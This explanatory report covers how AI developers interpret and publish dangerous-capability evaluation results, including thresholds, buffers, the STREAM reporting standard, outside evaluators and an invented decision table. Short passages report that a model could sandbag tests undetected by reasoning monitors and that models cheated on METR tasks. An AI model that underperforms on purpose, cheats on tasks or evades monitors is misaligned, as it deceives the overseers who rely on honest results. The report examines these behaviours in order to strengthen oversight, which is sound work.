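Suppose a developer thinks the danger begins at a true success rate of 70% on a set of tasks. It expects users to find better prompts and tools after release, which would add about 10 points. It therefore needs to catch any model whose true rate is already 60% or higher. If the test has 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points, and a model with a true rate of 60% would score below 52% only about one time in twenty. The developer should therefore act at a score of 52%, which is 18 points below the 70% danger level.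 With 400 tasks, it could wait until 56%. A larger test reduces the part of this buffer that covers chance but does not change the 10 points for later improvement.

A buffer produces false alarms by design. A model that scores 55% today would reach only 65% with better tools, which is below the danger level, but it would still set off an alarm with a 52% threshold nearly three times in four. A developer who thinks a miss is much worse than a false alarm will accept that, but one who thinks they are equally bad should choose a smaller buffer.

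The buffer may also need to allow time to build safeguards. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. OpenAI supplied updated versions a week after the preliminary findings. That was enough time to fix a model that no longer refused requests it should have refused, but it would not have been enough to build a new set of safeguards from scratch. If the warning comes one model earlier, the developer has months to build them.

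Caution at every stage can add up to more than anyone intended. A developer might count each refused question as a right answer, compare the result with an indicative threshold that already includes a buffer, and then apply safeguards because a small chance of danger remains. Each step is defensible, but the formula already accounts for a miss being worse than a false alarm, so the probability that goes into it should be a best estimate. Inflating that probability to be safe counts the same concern twice and makes it hard to tell from the decision how dangerous the developer thinks the model is.

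### If every model gets the label

A problem with precaution is that it may end up applying to every model, because developers can rule out less as models improve. OpenAI treats even Terra and Luna, the lower-cost versions of GPT-5.6, as High in both biology and cyber. If a label goes on every dangerous model and on 95% of safe ones, its likelihood ratio is 1/0.95, or 1.05, so an outsider learns almost nothing from it about whether a model is dangerous. Staff and customers may stop taking the label seriously, and companies that find the safeguards expensive will have an argument for loosening its definition.

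One answer is that the label exists to trigger safeguards and doesn't have to rank models. If none of a company's models can be cleared, all of them should have the safeguards, so it isn't a problem that they share a label. This works for safeguards that are easy enough to apply to every model, such as monitoring, but less well when the label triggers burdensome restrictions. The difference between a 6% and a 60% chance of danger then matters a great deal, and a single label covers both.

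The label also doesn't show whether the evidence is getting stronger or weaker. OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High because it couldn't rule out that level of capability. GPT-6.2 Astra is also High, but its scores are far above the median expert's, so the case for its classification is presumably stronger. Someone comparing the two has to go back to the test results, which are useful only if the developer has explained what would have changed its decision.

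### Results that a developer can read either way

In mid-2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and argued that they mostly did not support the companies' claims. His main complaint was that the companies published results that often looked strong, then said the models were safe enough without explaining how the results led to that conclusion.

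OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was approaching saturation, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results seemed to suggest that o3 did have dangerous capabilities, and certainly didn't rule that out. OpenAI didn't say what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently get users through the key bottlenecks. It supported this with scores on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests on Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its decision depended on. Stein-Perlman called the thresholds for the uplift experiment and for a set of bioweapons questions absurd.

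He found similar gaps in cyber. OpenAI said its models were not dangerous partly because they did not succeed often enough at professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI didn't say what success rate would count as dangerous. He was less critical of Google DeepMind here because its scores were low enough to suggest that its claim was right, though it hadn't published its thresholds either.

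Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were getting too little performance out of their models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so some of the gap may come from differences in the set-up. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, and then about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. If an indicative threshold had been set between those two scores, the number of attempts alone would have decided the classification.

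Stein-Perlman admitted that he had picked his examples because too little was public for a systematic analysis, and that the companies might have had good reasons they hadn't published. There is one fairly good reason in biology. Written tests may overstate how much a model helps a novice, and the later laboratory trial gives this some support. If they do, a developer is right to demand a very high score before concluding that the model is dangerous. But a developer that relies on this argument has to say so, or outsiders can't tell a considered judgement from a convenient one. So Stein-Perlman's main request was modest. He wanted companies to publish their results, explain how they interpreted them and say what would change their minds.

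Stelling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 by scoring what companies promise in advance instead of what they report afterwards. A company that copied whichever competitor did best on each criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. Its lowest score, 39%, would be on risk analysis and evaluation, the part of a framework that bears most directly on mixed results.

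Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which Stelling and colleagues describe as the maximum risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. The formula for the decision threshold needs nearly the same quantities. Without them, they argue, a company defines acceptable risk only implicitly, through the safeguards it chooses. Outsiders could sometimes infer how a company weighs the two kinds of error from those safeguards, but they would need to know the probability it assigned to the model being dangerous, which companies don't publish either. For example, a company that put the probability at 0.30 and still withheld the safeguards must have thought that a miss was less than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and few people would defend that ratio for a biological weapon.

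Some of this has improved. OpenAI at least made clear in its cards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex that the classifications were precautionary. For GPT-Rosalind-6, it published indicative thresholds alongside the adjusted and unadjusted scores, so outsiders can check that reasoning in a way they couldn't for o3. Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would affect companies' decisions much in practice. That now looks too pessimistic, since OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra over a result it was still investigating.

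Changes in who makes these judgements are harder to assess. Coulton reports that OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council in December 2025 to bring outside security practitioners into its work. OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team, but *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported in August that other departments had taken over responsibility for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. If several departments now share the work, each may apply its own burden of proof to the hazard it covers, and a written risk tolerance would matter more.

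### Thresholds that move after the results

A precise threshold gives little protection if the developer can change it after seeing the scores. Suppose that 70% and 80% are both reasonable thresholds for a test. A developer that commits to 70% in advance has to act on a model that scores 76%. If it can choose the threshold afterwards, it can pick 80% and clear that model, along with every other model that scores in the seventies.

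The rules of a test can change in the same way. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts at AI research tasks, for reasons he agreed with, but later reported results from a single attempt. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that its version of LAB-Bench was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a dangerous capability. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it omitted this warning and said only that the models were below the threshold.

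Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their written commitments from one version of a framework to the next without a clear justification. They object that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether a change improves a framework or weakens it. They don't argue against every change. If a laboratory trial shows that an exam overstates the danger, the developer should raise the exam's threshold.

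A developer could deal with most of this by classifying the current model under the old threshold and applying the new one from the next model onwards. If the old threshold is plainly wrong, the developer could publish the decision under both. If the two decisions differ, the model was cleared only because the threshold changed, and the developer should justify the change with reasons that would have been just as convincing before anyone knew the score.

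## How should uncertainty and disagreement be reported?

Outsiders can tell that a developer has moved a threshold only if it published the old one. They also can't tell from a list of scores what other choices went into a classification.

A reader who wants to check a conclusion needs to know the result of every test the developer ran. In the earlier four-test example, each test was positive for 80% of dangerous models. A dangerous model therefore has a 59% chance of at least one negative result across the four tests (1 − 0.8⁴), and an 89% chance across ten. A developer that chose which results to publish could usually find a negative result to publish, even for a dangerous model.

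For each test, the developer should explain how the task relates to the hazard. It should give the number of questions or participants and a confidence interval, so that readers can tell whether a three-point change is more than noise. It should also describe how it elicited the model's capabilities, and give the indicative threshold and the date it was set. When a model refuses some questions, raw counts of right, wrong and refused answers are more useful than a percentage, because readers can then calculate the score however they choose to treat refusals.

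When results conflict, readers need to know which one the developer trusted more, and why. A developer that discounts a laboratory trial because it was small might change its mind after a larger one, but a larger trial of the same kind won't help if the developer thinks the laboratory work was unlike the real threat.

Developers should also distinguish a test score from the probability that a model is dangerous. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of the safety benchmarks it covers reduce safety to pass or fail rates, treat those rates as calibrated probabilities, and ignore severity. (Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time.) A model that passes 40% of the tasks on a biology test could be almost certainly dangerous or almost certainly safe, depending on the tasks, so the score shouldn't be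 read as a 40% chance that the model is dangerous.

### The STREAM standard

The most detailed proposal for reporting such tests is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025). They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and wrote 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are paraphrased in the table.

| Group | Number of criteria | What the developer should report |
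|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat behind the test, any results that would rule the capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, quality checks, and details of the human or AI graders |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods for bringing out the model's full ability |
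| Performance | 3 | Representative scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and how the evaluator obtained them, or another point of comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence, what would show it to be wrong, predictions for the near future, the time available to interpret results before release, and notable disagreements |

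The interpretation criteria matter most when results are mixed. A falsification condition is a result that would show a conclusion to be wrong. For example, a developer might commit to classifying a model as High if it beats experts on two of three named tests. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to say whether they registered such conditions in advance, so that readers could tell if a developer changed a threshold after seeing the results.

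The time available for interpretation matters because a rushed panel is more likely to miss a mistake and has less chance to order another test. SecureBio, for instance, finished its report on GPT-6.2 Astra only four days before the release.

STREAM covers how well tests are reported, not how good they are, so a developer could describe a poor test perfectly and meet every criterion. The standard focuses on benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, although many of the conflicts in biology are between a benchmark and a trial. None of the 28 criteria explicitly requires developers to list every test they ran or explain why they trusted one result over another. The closest is the requirement to connect the conclusion with the evidence.

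### What three developers reported

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed available. The comparison uses a total of 23 criteria instead of STREAM's 28, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives. For example, a developer that uses an AI grader has no human graders to describe.

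Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met at least partly by one or more developers, and eight of those 16 were met fully. No developer met the remaining seven criteria even partly. But these figures combine the best parts of all three reports, and the reporting on any single test was much less complete.

| Model | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 that applied |
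| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (its best results) | 5 of 19 |

Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the VCT but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. Those gaps would be easy to fill. The criteria that no developer met include giving sample questions, describing elicitation in full and stating concrete falsification conditions. Zach Stein-Perlman had made a similar complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

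The missing details can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to worry about. When the researchers added expert scores from other sources, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is unfair to the experts on the VCT because they had to select every correct statement, while Gemini had to pick only one.

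The choice of format also hid o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1. OpenAI used the easier format and reported 59% for both models. When SecureBio tested them in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, but only a reader who knew the test well would have realised that the easier version might be near saturation.

Anthropic reported testing Claude Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but didn't publish a sample question. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan several steps, which greatly affects what a high score implies. Publishing even one, with any hazardous parts removed, would have helped a lot.

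The three researchers behind the comparison also helped write STREAM, so they had an interest in showing that developers needed it. But for most tests, two of them graded the reporting independently, all three discussed any disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. They admit the grading was still partly subjective. Their counts may also understate current practice, because OpenAI has since published indicative thresholds and both adjusted and unadjusted scores for GPT-Rosalind-6.

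### Standards for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can report results that a developer would prefer to leave out, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" and potential conflicts of interest, with no uniform rules for either side.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is an attempt to supply such rules. SecureBio helped develop the standard and has published an account of how it follows it. SecureBio requests versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and says publicly if its access was insufficient. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, though some companies pay the costs of testing. It chooses its own methods and controls the wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can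 flag confidential business information for redaction, but they can't remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether this materially affects the conclusions.

To keep its tests useful, SecureBio holds back a private set of tasks and regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the rest, which could reveal that a model had seen the other tasks. It also gives developers only summary scores on its private tests, so they can't improve a model's result by working on particular questions.

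These rules address pressure on the evaluator better than its dependence on the developer. A developer may not be able to edit SecureBio's report, but it could choose a different evaluator next time. Readers can at least look for signs of this dependence if every report discloses who paid, which model versions the evaluator received and how long it had them.

### Anthropic's guidance

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than specific capabilities. Refusals therefore need different treatment than in a dangerous-capability evaluation, where they hide the capability being measured. In a safety evaluation, they are part of the behaviour under test.

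Most of the advice on reporting applies to both kinds. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to define what they are measuring before they test, check AI graders against human experts, and report statistical uncertainty. It also wants them to document the test's configuration so that others can reproduce the result, since even the order of the answer options can change a score.

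AI graders need checking partly because their mistakes can all go in the same direction. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has cautioned that a grader may favour models from its own developer, or mark an answer containing harmful information as safe because it includes a warning. A confidence interval based on the number of questions doesn't cover this kind of error. If the grader always overlooks harmful details after a warning, adding more questions will narrow the interval without correcting the score.

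Developers also need to say what they counted as one result. Anthropic recommends failing a model if it responds inappropriately at any point in a simulated conversation. Suppose a model has an independent 98% chance of responding appropriately to each message. It would score 98% if the developer graded each response separately, but only 82% if the developer graded whole conversations with ten responses each. Both scores are correct, but readers can't compare either one with another model's score unless they know which method the developer used.

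### When one test gives several answers

An evaluator that doesn't know which of several answers is right can publish all of them, as METR did in its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The report estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and it said that none of the three was robust.

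Scoring cheated runs poses a problem similar to scoring refusals. Counting a cheated run as a failure can only lower the estimate, counting it as a success can only raise it, and excluding it would normally give a figure in between. An evaluator could defend any of these choices, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task as intended, but it might have been able to do it without cheating, and an attacker may not care how it succeeds.

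A change in scoring rule that makes only a moderate difference on an ordinary test can greatly change a model's time horizon, because success often declines slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's success rate falls by five percentage points each time task length doubles. If a different scoring rule raised its success rate by 23 points at every length, the time horizon would double 4.6 times, making it about 24 times as long. That is roughly the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours.

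Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. If a developer planned to add safeguards once a model's time horizon reached eight hours, all three estimates would support adding them. If the threshold were 40 hours, the decision would depend on how the developer scored cheating, and averaging the three estimates would hide that. Given METR's warning, readers also shouldn't treat 11.3 and 270 hours as the ends of a confidence interval, since the true value might lie outside them.

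The tools a model gets can affect its result as much as the scoring does. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, which tests general reasoning rather than a hazard. The organisation behind the test found that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the standard set of tools and 99.9% with a particularly powerful set. A developer that had to choose one figure would face the same temptation as one choosing between thresholds. Publishing both lets readers use the one that best fits their question.

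Some doubts about a test result can't be expressed as an interval around the score. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra says that the model could deliberately underperform on tests, or sandbag, without being detected by monitors of its written reasoning. This weakens the argument that a low score must reflect the model's real ability because nobody saw signs of sandbagging in its reasoning. It isn't evidence that Astra sandbagged any real test, since OpenAI found this mostly by telling the model to evade the monitors. A developer should repeat such a warning next to any low score that it uses to rule out a capability, because someone who looks up only the biology results may never read the section on monitoring.

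### When the reviewer disagrees

METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found inadequate support for the conclusion of its section on automated research. This criticism of the argument doesn't by itself mean that METR thought the risk was higher than Anthropic did. A reviewer can agree that a model is safe enough while thinking that the published evidence doesn't establish it. thezvi describes METR as doing this in one of its reviews, where it questioned a risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

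Reviewers should say separately whether they agree with a developer's conclusion and whether the evidence supports it. Suppose a reviewer agrees that a model's risk is low but finds the developer's argument "inadequately supported". If the developer reports only the agreement, it leaves out the more useful finding, because the next model could be dangerous and the developer could still clear it with the same weak argument. A critic who quotes only "inadequately supported" would give the impression that the reviewer considered the model dangerous. The developer should publish both answers, its own reply and any change it made to the decision.

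METR will soon be able to check more of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. With this access, METR should be able to tell whether an argument is weak or whether Anthropic has evidence that it didn't publish. Anthropic can fix a badly explained argument by writing more, but it may need new tests to fix a weak one.

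Disagreements within a panel should be reported in the same way. In the pilot study on malware, publishing only the experts' average of 48% would have hidden both the split between the two groups and the reason for it.

### Corrections

A correction is most useful when the developer explains the mistake as well as changing the number. In October, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2%, and its explanation about web search let readers see that the original comparison had been unfair to the other models. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on this test, and anyone still using the old figure would overstate the decline by 2.4 percentage points.

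The system card for GPT-6 Astra begins with a dated log of changes. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the original run. The log is less helpful for comparing models across cards, since OpenAI warns that older models' scores in a new card may come from later versions of those models, and that scores from earlier cards generally aren't directly comparable.

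When a developer changes a reported score without explaining why, readers have to guess the reason. Fortune noticed that several scores in OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra had changed between versions. One of Sol's scores went from 83% to 80.5% and back. The draft that OpenAI gave to journalists listed 98.6% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, while the live page said 99.99%. OpenAI replied that it always verifies scores before publication, so changes between a draft and the final version are normal. That seems reasonable for corrections to a draft. Once a page is public, though, a short note on each change would take OpenAI almost no effort and would spare readers from wondering whether it had chosen the most flattering run.

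An evaluator should also explain how an error affects its conclusion. Mathur quotes the AI Security Institute, which disclosed that a setup error in Zero Energy had let both models start from "assumed compromise" and told readers not to treat the results as evidence about breaking in.

### Hazardous detail and trade secrets

Complete openness would sometimes be dangerous. A sample question might reveal a useful step in making a weapon, and a transcript of a successful jailbreak would help others repeat it. Publishing test questions also lets them leak into the training data of later models, which spoils the test.

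The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should state what a test is for and what kind of user it represents, since readers need this to interpret the other details. In AISI's summary, evaluators should be as transparent as possible but practise "selective disclosure", withholding things like hazardous datasets and insights into jailbreaks.

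The hazard justifies withholding much less of a report than developers might want to withhold. The number of questions, the confidence interval, the refusal rate and the indicative threshold contain no instructions for making anything. Publishing a high score could still attract someone looking for a capable model, a risk that McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. But developers already advertise their models' skill in biology and coding, so hiding the score on a virology exam probably does very little to reduce that risk.

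Commercial secrecy is a weaker justification, because the company that benefits from withholding the information also decides what to withhold. Some commercial secrecy is still legitimate. Anthropic mentions details of computing power and training, which competitors could use and which most readers don't need to judge a test result. A competitor seems less likely to profit from knowing that a trial had 60 participants in each group.

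McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving details that must stay private to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including a statement from that party in the report. In it, the reviewer should explain what they saw and whether anything withheld would change the conclusion. "An independent expert reviewed our results" isn't enough, because the expert might have seen only a summary. Even with a good statement, readers have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer, so the reviewer's funding and other ties to the developer have to be public.

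### A sample evidence table

In this invented example, a developer has to decide whether its model, Heron-2, gives novices meaningful help with a known biological threat. The developer set all the thresholds before testing and ran no other tests on this hazard. Every test used a version of the model that rarely refuses.

| Test and link to the hazard | Result | 95% interval | Elicitation and refusals | Indicative threshold | Reading |
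|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology exam: knowledge that a novice lacks | 116 of 200 right (58%) | 51–65% | One attempt with web search; 8 refusals counted as wrong (62% if counted as right) | 45% | Positive |
| Troubleshooting questions: advice after a failed experiment | 33 of 60 right (55%) | 42–67% | One attempt with web search; no refusals | 50% | Inconclusive |
| Uplift trial on harmless laboratory work: practical help | 9 of 60 novices finished with the model and 6 of 60 without it (ratio 1.5) | 0.57–3.95 | Four hours of training in using the model; no refusals | Ratio of 2 | Inconclusive |
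| Expert probing: quality of help in long conversations | 1 of 5 specialists called the help meaningful | Too few specialists for a useful interval | Two days per specialist; no refusals | 3 of 5 | Negative |

The developer's panel started with a probability of 0.30 that the model had the capability. It considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, so it applies safeguards above 1/11, or about 0.09. The panel gave the exam result a likelihood ratio of 3 and the specialists' verdict a ratio of 0.5. The trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling from 10% to 20%, so its failure to find a significant effect gets a ratio of about 0.7. The troubleshooting questions get no separate weight because they overlap with the exam. The odds are

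(0.3/0.7) × 3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45

which is a probability of 0.31. One member of the panel disagreed. She thinks the exam is no evidence of practical help, which makes its ratio 1, and she trusts the specialists more, with a ratio of 0.2. Her odds are

(0.3/0.7) × 1 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.06

which is a probability of about 0.06, below the threshold for safeguards.

| Decision record for Heron-2 | |
|---|---|
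| Decision | Apply the stronger safeguards before release |
| How the panel resolved the conflict | It gave the negative expert verdict some weight, but not enough to outweigh the exam, and treated the trial as too small to settle the question |
| Dissenting view | One of seven members puts the probability at 0.06 and would release the model without the stronger safeguards |
| Outside reviewer | Agrees with the decision, but thinks the panel has not justified its likelihood ratio for the exam |
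| Time to interpret the results | 15 working days |
| Withheld from the public | All exam questions except one edited example; the reviewer saw the full set and says this does not affect the conclusion |
| Result that would change the decision | No significant benefit in a new trial with about 260 novices in each group, which would have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 10% to 20%. The panel's probability would fall to about 0.05 |
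| Result that would change the dissenter's mind | A significant benefit in the same trial, which would raise her probability to about 0.52 |
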